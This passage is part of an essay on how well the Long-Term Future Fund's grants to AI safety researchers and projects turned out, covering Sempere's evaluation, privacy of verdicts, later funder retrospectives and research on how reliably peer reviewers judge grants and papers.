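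The two turned out to agree on most of this. The other commenter had been talking only about what people should write about a named person, not what they should privately believe. He was also comfortable drawing public conclusions about a round of grants. If seven of ten grants that should have had visible results had none, he would think less of the fund's average grant. By that standard, 6 of 23 is only mild evidence against the fund, particularly since some of the six may never have been likely to produce anything an outsider could find.

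### Few of the grants were for alignment research

It would be a mistake to quote any of these percentages as the failure rate of alignment research. The two rounds covered a wide variety of projects, as a count of all 28 by main purpose shows:

| Main purpose | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research by an individual | 4 | $120,000 |
| Other research by an individual, such as AI strategy or psychology | 4 | $140,000 |
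| Forecasting platforms and communities | 4 | $187,000 |
| Events and training programmes | 5 | $94,650 |
| An individual's own study | 1 | $10,000 |
| Community projects, outreach and personal support | 5 | $167,000 |
| General support for organizations | 5 | $300,000 |
| Total | 28 | $1,018,650 |

Some of these grants fit more than one row, but no reasonable sorting would make alignment research by individuals a large part of the total. It got about 12% of the money, in four grants of $30,000, one of them Turner's. Sempere may have left some of the four out because of a conflict of interest. Even if he had judged all four and published the results, they would be too few to support a general claim. If three had succeeded, the usual 95% interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 19% to 99%.

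In answer to a question, Sempere described how different kinds of grants had done. He said individuals pursuing research directions "mostly did legibly well", meaning that an outsider could see good results. This is encouraging, but it covers at most about eight people, half of whom worked on something other than technical alignment.

The researchers who did less well seemed to him to have had vaguer plans, although some people with vague plans also succeeded. He suspected hindsight, since he might have called a research direction vague because it had failed. He had never seen the applications, only the fund's short descriptions of the grants and its reasons for funding them. Conferences and workshops generally took place as promised, perhaps because their organizers knew more precisely what they would do. Individuals did better than organizations, but there were few organizations to compare.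 There was only one grant for studying, so he couldn't draw any conclusion about that kind of grant.

People who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better, which was the most useful pattern for a funder. Sempere thought this suggested a model in which people first show they can do the work by doing it for free, and get paid later. Turner fits this model well, since he had designed his impact measure and posted about it before he applied. Sempere said the model has tradeoffs but didn't name them. An obvious one is that some people can't afford to work unpaid, so a fund that requires a track record will miss talented people without savings.

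In the comments, the person who had read the full private evaluation described the same pattern. They found few of the verdicts surprising and guessed that regular readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum could predict most of them from the names alone. They said people who had previously provided something valuable, as opposed to merely seeming prestigious, had gone on to provide more. If that's right, a funder can learn a lot from what applicants have already done. But the evaluation may also have been less independent than it looked, because someone who spends a few minutes on each grantee will tend to rely on reputation, and people with good reputations have more posts to find.

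### A video channel and a Moscow community hub

Sempere published only two verdicts with his reasons. One was about Robert Miles, whose videos on alignment had become far more popular since his grant. Sempere calculated a cost of 7 cents a view, on the assumption that Miles received one grant a year. His own figures don't quite give that result. Nine videos with an average of 107,000 views make 963,000 views, so the cost per view is:

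- One grant: $39,000 ÷ 963,000 ≈ 4 cents
- Two grants of the same size: $78,000 ÷ 963,000 ≈ 8 cents

It is better to assume two grants, because the fund renewed Miles's grant in late 2020. Including two years of his Patreon income, about $24,000, the cost is 11 cents. Sempere wrote that even 30 cents would be pretty cheap, so the small error doesn't affect his verdict.

He mentioned the Patreon money because it reduces the fund's share of the credit. He was thinking in terms of the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among people who achieve something together. Suppose Miles needed both the grant and the Patreon money to make the nine videos. If either had been missing, he would have made none, so each source has a counterfactual impact of nine videos, and the two impacts add up to eighteen. The Shapley value gives each source half the credit, so the total is the nine videos that exist.

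Views may not be the right thing to count. In his application, which EA Funds quoted, Miles said he wanted technically minded young people to learn that AI safety was a real field and was hiring, and wanted others in the field to have good explanations to share. He also hoped that making the videos would get him to read enough to become a technical researcher himself. Habryka liked that Miles was trying to interest future researchers and not simply attract the largest possible audience. If one view in 100,000 led to a new researcher, two grants of $39,000 each would have produced almost ten researchers for about $8,000 each. At one in a million, they would have produced about one, for roughly $80,000. Either could be a good use of money, but Sempere could not tell which rate was closer to the truth.

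The other published verdict was about Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow where visitors paid for their time instead of for drinks. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for it in April 2019. His team wanted to hire two more people, run better workshops, and build a website where members could announce their own meetings. Kocherga also needed to cover its costs until it became profitable. Its events attracted roughly 100 people a week at the time.

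As a non-Russian, Sempere found Kocherga difficult to judge, so he made an exception and asked Matyuhin, who answered in some detail. The grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it no longer needed outside money. Kocherga had moved its activities online and was holding 8 to 12 events a week, with about 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere concluded that the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier, and rated the grant "as successful as expected".

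That seems fair if the main expectation was that Kocherga would survive and support itself. But the application also described a more ambitious goal, a working model for new communities around the world. Audience numbers had changed little, if online registrations can be compared with in-person attendance at all. Habryka had hoped above all that talented people and ideas from Russia would reach groups elsewhere that work on the long-term future. He already suspected in 2019 that the language barrier was keeping him from hearing about good work in Russia. Sempere's evaluation doesn't cover whether people and ideas reached those groups, and this would have been hard to find out from a few web searches and a message to the organizer.

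Neither example is a research grant, and Sempere judged both favourably, so readers never saw what he considered a failed research project. He might have meant a grantee who did nothing, one who wrote three weak posts, or one who worked hard on an idea that turned out to be wrong.

### Why the other verdicts stayed private

Sempere had written an assessment of each grantee and shown the document to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He then asked forum readers how much of such a document an evaluator should publish. *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community* (Sempere, 2021) lists options from releasing every verdict to releasing only the totals. He had chosen to release the totals and two examples, one about a fairly public figure and one he asked permission to share, because this seemed least risky.

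He expected some people to find an evaluation unwelcome, unfair or stressful. Researchers who had nothing to show for a grant might already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could make others treat them worse. Most of them had probably taken a risky bet that was worth taking, and had done nothing wrong. His judgements were also fairly speculative after such a short search, and a mistake would hurt the person concerned far more than him. Even the favourable verdict on Kocherga mentioned that its main organizer had been feeling somewhat burnt out, so the other verdicts may have been similarly personal.

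The drawback is that only a small group can check 21 of the 23 verdicts, so readers can't point out errors in them and donors can't learn which kinds of project went wrong. The managers who made the decisions saw more of the evidence than the donors did.

Commenters were more willing to see organizations evaluated in public than individuals. One argued that it was fair to publicly evaluate any organization that asked the public for money, but was unsure about individuals paid by a fund that depended on public donations. Another worried that if outsiders regularly published evaluations of individuals, people would stop applying, especially for speculative projects that easily look like a waste of money to someone who doesn't know the details. Careless reviewers would make this worse, and it would be hard to encourage good reviews without also getting bad ones.

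The fund had already faced a similar problem in 2020, when people told it that its detailed reports might be putting applicants off. In November of that year it made its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a doctoral student in technical AI safety. Because donors couldn't judge the grant for themselves, the fund asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with no role at the fund, to review it. He thought it was clearly good enough to fund, although he saw a small risk that the student would leave safety research after graduating. An outside reviewer could in principle also review a grant after the money is spent, and report on the results without naming anyone.

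Removing the names from Sempere's evaluation wouldn't have worked as well, because the fund had already published who received each grant and why. One reader suggested showing the details only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement. Another thought a harsh verdict would be easier to bear if it appeared among twenty than if it appeared alone.

There was also a practical argument about showing drafts to the people concerned. It takes time, but it catches small mistakes that annoy them and make readers trust the rest less. Sempere didn't mind readers judging him by such mistakes. He was unsure how often he was wrong, and thought errors in unimportant details might help people estimate it. He does reasonably well by that measure. His cost per view is slightly off, his table gives 13% for a share of the money that should round to 14%, and his total differs from the fund's lists by $20,000.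 Such errors are normal in quick work and don't change the results, but they are also a reason to be glad he didn't publish twenty hasty verdicts about named people.

The simplest proposal was to let each grantee veto publication, and to report only whether the verdict was positive or negative for those who vetoed it. This would protect people who wanted privacy and keep the totals complete, but the published details would probably be too flattering, since people who expect a good verdict have less reason to refuse. One person who received a grant in 2019 offered in the comments to have their evaluation published. Another commenter had assumed that this grant was one of the five Sempere hadn't judged.

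## What funders and outside reviewers checked afterwards

Sempere judged most grantees by what he found through a search engine. The fund's managers had better evidence, because grantees sent them a progress report every six months. One manager wrote in 2024 that these reports helped when the same person applied again. The fund had also tried office hours, which some grantees used to discuss their progress. Others asked to switch projects, or offered money back because they felt they had underperformed.

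The grant agreements often let the fund reclaim money if progress was unsatisfactory, but the manager was nervous about using that clause unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress in advance. Defining it is hard for research, where finding out that an idea doesn't work can count as good progress.

Progress reports are imperfect evidence, because the person writing one may want another grant and the reader may be the manager who chose that person. But they can settle questions that an outsider would get wrong. In their report on the July 2021 grants, Bergal and colleagues listed $10,000 for a competition to build better measures of happiness. They added a note in September 2022 that the recipient, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, had never taken the money. Anyone who searched for the competition without seeing that note would have found nothing and probably counted the grant as a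 failure.

### What managers wrote when they renewed a grant

The fund mostly comments publicly on earlier work when it explains why it is giving someone more money. In 2021 Joe Collman received $35,000, his third grant, for research on AI safety via debate. In this proposal, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide questions that would otherwise be too hard. Adam Gleave wrote that Collman had found a new problem with the proposal. Collman also had a promising idea for splitting each debater into separate agents, one of which lacks some of the information, but Gleave couldn't assess it fully because there was no detailed write-up yet.

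Gleave also had doubts, because after several years of funding he would normally want to see a record of successful projects, and Collman had produced little that others could read. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the problems were risky, but warned that concrete output would count for more next time. The renewal was therefore a mixed verdict, though anyone counting only renewals would have recorded it as a plain success.

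By 2023 the fund had given Turner three grants of about $30,000 each and approved $220,000 for another year. Habryka said that year that he had never been excited about the power-seeking theorems, and that he wasn't very excited about Turner's newer work on how training shapes a system's values either. But he thought the grants were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner kept finding more of interest than he had expected in directions that looked fruitless to him. He thought it especially important to reward a researcher who shows a funder to be partly wrong. He also regretted the formal academic style of the theorems, which had led people to read too much into them.

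Habryka's verdict is persuasive because it goes against his own taste and includes a criticism, but he didn't have space to explain which results changed his mind.

Habryka had much less evidence to judge by when the fund gave Kosoy another $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. He had still engaged relatively little with her agenda and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He relied on references again, and told readers that he didn't particularly trust his own predictions about what the work would achieve. The renewal shows that people he respected still thought well of her, but it adds little to what they had said the first time.

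Bergal and colleagues showed every report to the grantee before publishing it, which is unlikely to have encouraged harsh verdicts, though Gleave's comments show that it didn't rule out criticism. Payout reports also leave out grantees whom the fund turned down for a second grant. Zhang's comments on results in 2024 likewise covered a few grants that he had picked himself.

### Fewer names to look up

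After the fund made public reports optional in 2021, more grantees gradually opted out of them. Only two did so at the end of that year. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Bergal and colleagues left 52 grantees out of the public report at the grantees' request. These grantees received $1.41 million, and they accounted for about 16% of the grants and 12% of the money.

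The next report introduced a middle option. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, counted 13 grantees who wanted no public report and another 25 who wanted to be anonymous, so that readers could see the grant but not the name. Zhang and colleagues give the total as 141 grants and $5.36 million. If all 38 grantees were among those paid:

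- No public report: 13 ÷ 141 ≈ 9% of grants, and 10% of the money
- Anonymous: 25 ÷ 141 ≈ 18% of grants, and 15% of the money
- Together: 38 ÷ 141 ≈ 27% of grants, and 25% of the money

Someone who repeated Sempere's search on this round would have no name to type in for more than a quarter of the grants.

People at the fund gave understandable reasons for the policy. Most applicants who asked for privacy didn't want the public to associate them with effective altruism. This was easiest to sympathize with when the applicant was early in their career and asking for a small sum. A few worked on topics where publicity could be dangerous, but the fund was careful not to use those cases to justify the other private grants. It considered letting donors restrict their money to public grants, or showing private write-ups to people who gave enough.

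The missing grants are probably not typical. The 52 grantees of 2022 and 2023 received about $27,000 on average, compared with about $39,000 for the others. That fits the explanation that many were junior people on short stipends, whose results an evaluator of individual grants would most like to see.

### Ten researcher-days on the selection process

Giving What We Can, an outside organization that advises donors on where to give, examined the fund's internal workings as part of a review of six organizations that recommend charities or make grants. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) summarizes its conclusions. The review took about ten researcher-days per organization, and much of that time went to planning, internal discussion and correspondence.

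The researchers began with a general list of questions and asked each organization for information. They then chose the questions their recommendation would depend on and asked the organization to comment on them. They kept investigating until they felt they could justify a decision.

They decided in the LTFF's favour because they thought it had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of use for more money, and they knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can listed the LTFF as a top-rated fund and promised it half the budget of a new Giving What We Can fund for reducing these risks. The other half went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, because the researchers couldn't find a good reason to prefer either fund.

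The researchers also complained that the fund was slow to answer applicants and that its managers didn't write down their reasoning fully or well enough. They blamed both problems mainly on a steep rise in applications, which the managers were struggling to keep up with. The poor notes matter more to anyone who wants to check results later, because Sempere had already had to reconstruct the managers' expectations, and thinner notes would make that harder.

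Most of this evaluation was about how the fund chose its grants, and Giving What We Can's summary has no count of how many succeeded. A reviewer can see from a file that the manager called two referees, asked why the applicant wasn't at a university, and compared the request with similar ones. Those are good signs, but the applicant may still have discovered nothing, and a manager who skipped these steps may have funded an excellent paper. It makes sense for donors to look at the process, because they can do so immediately and results may take years. But this assumes that more careful selection leads to better research, and the only way to test that is to look at the research.

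In the full report on the LTFF, the researchers acknowledged that they had conflicts of interest, little expertise of their own in the field, and limited access to outside experts. They also lacked relevant information, partly because the fund wasn't designed with this kind of evaluation in mind.

A donor later complained that the recommendation had made the LTFF look comparable to GiveWell, which is known for its detailed studies of health charities. The former staff member who had written the report replied that the aim was to help people do the most good by their own values, and that this could mean recommending a less thoroughly vetted option. "Top-rated" meant roughly the best choice the researchers knew of for someone who already cared about these risks. That use of the term is defensible, but many donors must have read it as a judgment about results.

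### A game about an off switch

In 2024 a forum user browsed the fund's grants database to see what had become of some of the projects. The user chose to write about a $100,000 grant made in July 2022 to a small games company for a video game about the stop button problem. The game was supposed to explain to the public, scientists and engineers why an AI system might prevent people from switching it off.

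This case prompted several fund managers to explain publicly how they follow up on grants. It isn't evidence about how well alignment researchers do, because it wasn't a research grant and didn't go to an individual.

The reviewer found no trace of the game after almost two years. The company had released only one game, a city simulator from 2020, and had since abandoned it. A search like this is unlikely to miss a game made for the general public.

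The manager who evaluated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, though the company might still publish something. In this manager's experience, most early projects of this kind come to nothing, and $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good software engineer's time at market rates. The fund made the grant when money was unusually plentiful and probably wouldn't make it again.

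Another manager believed that the company had put in the hours it promised. The fund hadn't split the payment into stages that depended on results. Doing so might have been a good idea, but working out suitable conditions could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. This manager also wrote that, according to progress reports, the few speculative outreach projects the fund had supported had rarely worked out. This assessment of a whole type of grant became public only because somebody complained about a video game.

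One commenter thought that the usual defence, that a fund like this has to accept many failures, works better for research than for games. Nobody can promise that a research question has an answer, but a company that takes money to make a game should nearly always produce a game, even if it can't promise that people will like it.

The reviewer also claimed to have found numerous other cases, many of them worse, including independent researchers whose proposals had not led to any published papers. The reviewer gave no list or count, so readers couldn't check this. The claim could well be true, but Wentworth's first grants might also have failed if judged by published papers, since he presented his early theorems in forum posts.

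The second manager asked for the reviewer's list to compare it with the internal progress reports. If the two differed widely, the manager thought, the fund should perhaps put more effort into explaining why it considered the grants valuable. The manager evidently expected the internal reports to be right, but a large difference could also have meant that the fund was too generous to its own grantees. An outsider with access to both would have been better able to tell which was true.

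### The retrospective the managers wanted to write

The managers agreed that they should publish more evaluations of past grants, and had been saying so for a while. In 2023, a commenter asked how many of the people the fund had paid to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later. A fund representative answered that retrospective evaluations were under way, and that the fund wanted outside groups to do most of them to reduce bias. The fund's own quick checks suggested that such grants were often quite useful, and it hoped to have figures to share within a few months.

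A year later, the second manager in the video-game discussion wrote that the fund had commissioned some work of this sort and had been unhappy with the results. It isn't clear whether the problem was the quality of the evaluation or its findings, or whether this was the work the fund had mentioned in 2023. The manager thought a better attempt should be a priority for the following six months, and listed technical AI safety, broken down by area, as the first thing to evaluate. A colleague wrote that public retrospectives would be one of the first things they did if they had more free time.

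Commenters had some sensible ideas about the cost. One thought that 2% to 8% of the budget would be reasonable, and another suggested paying an outside evaluator 2%. For the 141 grants in the last payout report that would have been:

- At 2%: $107,000, or about $760 per grant
- At 8%: $429,000, or about $3,000 per grant

The lower figure pays for perhaps a day of a skilled person's time on each grant. That would be enough to read the progress report, look at what the grantee had published and send a few emails, but not to find out whether a theorem matters. Sempere couldn't do even that much for most of his 23.

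No full retrospective of the Long-Term Future Fund seems to have appeared before it closed in August 2026. In the closing announcement, one of its managers described the fund's track record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and gave this as the main reason for not handing the name to a new team. That was fair to donors, who might otherwise have credited the new team with a reputation it hadn't earned. But donors would need a retrospective to find out whether those people had judged well, which still matters because some of the managers are continuing to make grants elsewhere.

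The announcement covers what will happen to the remaining money and open applications. It doesn't mention a retrospective or what will happen to the progress reports, which are probably the best existing evidence on several hundred grants. The same manager wrote that the fund had deliberately relied on people who mostly do other work, so that their judgement would stay close to real research and organizations. This may have helped them choose grants, but people with another main job are unlikely to have a spare month to review old ones.

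Giving What We Can decided that its favourable 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a somewhat different purpose. It plans to evaluate the new fund once it has a track record, most likely in early 2027. The fund will be about half a year old by then, so the evaluators will again be able to examine how it chooses grants but very few of its grantees' results.

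### What the new databases record

Finding out who funded whom has become much easier. Manifund, an online funding platform, built a database called Trace that combines grant lists from EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and many others. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants since 2003, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, and that some totals for funders who don't report their donations are guesses.

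Manifund's *Trace* has sections for grants, funders, recipients and charts, but none for results. Its makers would like to add comments and endorsements later. An evaluator could still use it to see whether a researcher who got $30,000 from one fund later got $200,000 from another, which used to take an afternoon of searching.

A second project, grantmaking.ai, mostly helps donors choose. Researchers and organizations post public profiles with their funding needs, and experienced reviewers recommend the ones they like. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the team also announced a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, and promised to make all applications, reviews and decisions public. The priority deadline was 13 July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*, so it is too early for results. But if the team keeps its promise, someone who checks on these grants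 in 2028 will be able to read the applications, which Sempere never saw, and compare the reviewers' predictions with what happened.

Lightcone Commons, which received much of the LTFF's last money to distribute, is more closed. Evaluators recommend grants, and each funder decides whose recommendations to follow. By default, only funders, evaluators and others who make grants through the platform can see an application, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. Funders can also read records of the evaluators' debates, which are meant to help them learn which evaluators to trust. These records could become a very good way to assess the evaluators' judgement if somebody later adds what the grantees did.

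The evaluators' pay doesn't depend on that, however. Lightcone Commons gives them 2% of the money that funders allocate on their advice, and they earn it long before anyone knows how the research went. An evaluator with a poor record might eventually lose clients, but only if someone checks that record. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026), an evaluator in the first round, expected the round to make about $20 million in grants, with recommendations by late October 2026. The platform has already announced that it has decided on the round's grants.

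### Other funders look back

Among the other funders of individuals, Manifund has published the most detailed retrospective. Since 2023 it has given budgets to "regrantors", people who know the field and can give the money to anyone they choose. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents six of its biggest successes, some of which cover more than one grant.

The best example of an individual research grant is the $25,000 that Joseph Bloom received in July 2023 to extend six months of independent work by another six. He released SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, another interpretability project. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Robert Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received $7,200 for five weeks of research when he would otherwise have been applying for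 jobs. He called the grant "absolutely clutch" in his final report, and a year after receiving it he founded an organization that has since raised more than $2 million.

Manifund makes its boldest claim about the $143,000 that its regrantors gave in 2023 to Timaeus, a new research organization. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Manifund treated its early grants like shares in a start-up and calculated that their value had grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting.

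This is a clever way to quantify early support, but it measures how much money an organization attracted rather than what it discovered. The later funders weren't entirely independent judges either. Manifund (2025) had itself said that its regrantors' public praise probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and if so, that money isn't independent evidence that the praise was right.

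The six successes received about $741,000 in total, or 14% of the regranting budget. Manifund chose them partly from a ranking by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and made clear that they were not typical results. Its dashboard of regrants is public, so someone could assess the other 86% the same way, but apparently nobody has.

The large foundations have published less about what became of individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists a total of $6,725,013 for people planning careers in reducing catastrophic risks, for the years 2022 to 2024. A donor can't tell from this total how many of them moved into such careers. Donors can't judge by renewals either, because the foundation normally treats these as one-off grants. Coefficient Giving's public database of grants also has gaps, since Manifund (2026) couldn't find the $160 million for Resolution there.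 The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't appear to have published any retrospective of its grants to individuals.

The method that takes the least work so far is to ask recipients how things are going, as the blog Astral Codex Ten does in its grants programme for all kinds of projects, from antibiotics to local politics. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* prints their answers after one year or three, with the blogger's comments in between. In 2024, a commenter had suggested something similar to the LTFF, an automatic questionnaire with random checks to keep people honest. Many ACX recipients sent no update, some because the request had landed in their spam folder. The blog lists their projects anyway, so readers can see which answers are missing.

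## How a single research result is judged

Someone other than the grantee has to judge whether the funded work was good. For a single paper or theorem, that person can look at publication and citations, forum votes, LessWrong's annual review, expert opinion, use by other researchers, and the grantee's later grants and jobs. Hardly any of these exist to judge grants, and they often conflict.

### Publication and citations

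Acceptance at a conference means that a few reviewers and a senior organizer liked a paper on one occasion. To test how much the decision depends on the committee, NeurIPS, which later published Turner's theorem, sent a random tenth of its 2014 submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that went through both, the committees both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and disagreed about the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of what the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the conference's two organizers, Cortes and Lawrence, estimates that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that reviewers didn't share, even after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the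 committees' final scores, about the same as in 2014.

Anyone can look up citations in a free database, but they take years to accumulate. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found practically no correlation (0.05) between its accepted papers' review scores and their citations. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced elsewhere, better scores did go with more citations, though *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) notes that the correlation wasn't large. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognizing poor papers but bad at recognizing good ones.

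Citation counts miss most of what happens on forums and inside companies. They also depend on who wrote the paper. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which studies whether prestige helps authors in peer review, adjusts for how widely other researchers already cited an author, to avoid mistaking fame for quality. A weak project can be cited often if it has a famous co-author or supplies a dataset that hundreds of papers each mention in one sentence. Interesting mistakes can also attract citations, because critical citations count as much as admiring ones. People still cite Turner's power-seeking theorem while repeating his own warning about it.

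### Votes on the forum

A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum has a public score, called karma, which adds up readers' votes. An evaluator can easily look it up within days of the post's publication. Karma mostly reflects how much readers liked a post when it was new. It leaves out people who used the idea later without voting, and it undercounts difficult work because few readers can follow something like a regret bound well enough to vote on it.

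The votes a post gets can be a poor measure of how much later work uses it. The early report on sparse autoencoders by Sharkey and two colleagues, which both 2023 teams built on, had 126 points and 17 links from later posts in one count of links between posts. A general post about strategies for containing AI had the same number of links but 647 points. A clearly written post on a topical subject by a popular author usually gets many votes, even if the research behind it is thin.

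### The annual review

LessWrong tries to correct for early enthusiasm by having users vote on posts again each winter. The vote covers posts from the previous calendar year, which are by then one to two years old. LessWrong says the delay lets users see which posts are still useful after the hype has faded and flaws have had time to surface.

Users first spend two weeks nominating posts by voting for them, and a post needs two votes to continue. They then have four weeks to write reviews, and a post without any review drops out. A final vote takes another two weeks, and each voter has 500 points to spend. According to *Are we full of bullshit?*, which launched the review of 2024's posts, a vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can give the strongest vote to at most eleven posts.

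Very few posts get that far:

| Posts written in | All posts | Nominated | Reviewed | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 50 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 50 |

The figures come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. Roughly 96% of the posts never reached the final vote, so a grantee's absence from it is very weak evidence of failure. A place in the top 50 is much more informative, but it reflects the judgment of a small group. For 2024, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, with votes from high-standing users counting for more. Kosoy was one of the most active reviewers that year, and the organizer thanked her for looking at different kinds of posts from everyone else.

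One commenter objected that a review meant to find the best posts is a poor way to find out whether popular ones were false. Another answered that anyone can compare the original votes with the review's results and see which popular posts dropped out. Critics also have a reason not to be the first to review a bad post, because the first review helps it reach the final vote. A weak project may do well because the people voting in the winter are largely the people who liked it the first time.

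A year may also be too short to judge a result. Turner rewrote his post on power-seeking for the review in December 2020. Two and a half years later, he called it practically irrelevant to alignment. By then the review was covering newer posts.

### Expert opinion

An expert can judge whether a proof is right, whether an experiment tests what it is supposed to test, and whether the result matters. Outsiders rarely see these opinions because funders collect them by email and researchers collect them by sharing drafts. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried reviewing posts publicly to learn what peer review for alignment might look like.

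In January 2023, *Review AI Alignment posts* reported that many people in the field wanted more reviewing. One researcher it named as a supporter replied that he had mixed feelings. He expected reviewers to repeat old arguments about whether a piece of work was worth doing, when authors mainly needed comments on the details. He also thought reviewers would have to be more competent than the authors. Someone answered that they only had to make *different* mistakes. The researcher gave authors private feedback on papers, and guessed that making it public would take about ten times as much work.

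A weak project can get good references if the referees are the author's friends or share the author's assumptions. It can also get them if it is so difficult that nobody feels qualified to object.

### How far reviewers agree

Medical research has much better evidence on expert opinion, though mostly about proposals rather than finished results. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) simulated grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They compared ratings and written comments by 43 reviewers on the same group of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) quotes the researchers, who were surprised that each reviewer turned weaknesses into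 scores consistently but that different reviewers did so very differently.

The applications were all fairly good, and reviewers might agree more if some were bad. The NIH had eventually funded every application, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. But agreement was also low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had never received funding.

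Discussion among reviewers doesn't make their scores much more reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so reviewers had persuaded one another without getting closer to what another panel would have decided.

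The largest recent study is Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated a single review's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. It was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews helps, and a standard formula shows how much. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has

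k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, four reviews give a reliability of 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5, and twelve give 0.75, which researchers commonly consider good. The Norwegian funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application but had 3 to 5.

Specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. The specialists may know more things worth disagreeing about, or they may receive the hardest applications.

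Reviewers for some funders do agree well. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers for a European Union research programme agreed very well even before they discussed the applications, although its methods make it hard to compare with the other studies. Agreement also depends on the quality of the applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but for only 33–35% of the best ones. Reviewers at NeurIPS were also better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

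This limits what an evaluator can learn by checking one measure against another. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that no other method can match reviewers' scores closely if the reviewers disagree with each other. When an expert dislikes a widely cited paper, the expert may be wrong.

### What reviewers' scores predict

The best-known evidence in favour of grant reviewers is a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who compared the scores of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with what the grants produced. After controlling for each applicant's field, publication record, earlier grants and institution, they found that a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The reviewers had apparently noticed something about the proposals that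 the applicants' records didn't show.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only half of these grants, choosing by score, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

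Both results can be true. The average grant in Li and Agha's data had 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, far less than the standard deviation of 574. That difference is easy to detect across a hundred thousand grants but almost useless for predicting how a particular one will turn out.

These studies follow only funded projects. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, for example, could examine only 227 successful applications out of 2,063. A proposal that one reviewer loved and the others disliked would usually have been rejected and so left out of the analysis.

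Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a large machine-learning conference had rejected, many of which later appeared elsewhere. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have added papers that ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random selection. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer would have done no better than choosing at random.

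The second finding is uncomfortable for small funds, where one manager's excitement can decide a grant. But it concerns average citations, and Wang found citation records for only about 70% of the papers. A lone enthusiast might still help find the rare paper that turns out to be extremely important, which is the aim of hits-based giving.

### Small grants in a young field

Some of this evidence should also apply to alignment grants. One person's verdict is unreliable in every field where anyone has measured it, and reviewers seem better at spotting bad work than at ranking good work. Agreement after a discussion is also weaker evidence than agreement reached separately, so the top scores that four LTFF managers gave Wentworth are stronger evidence if the managers hadn't discussed him first.

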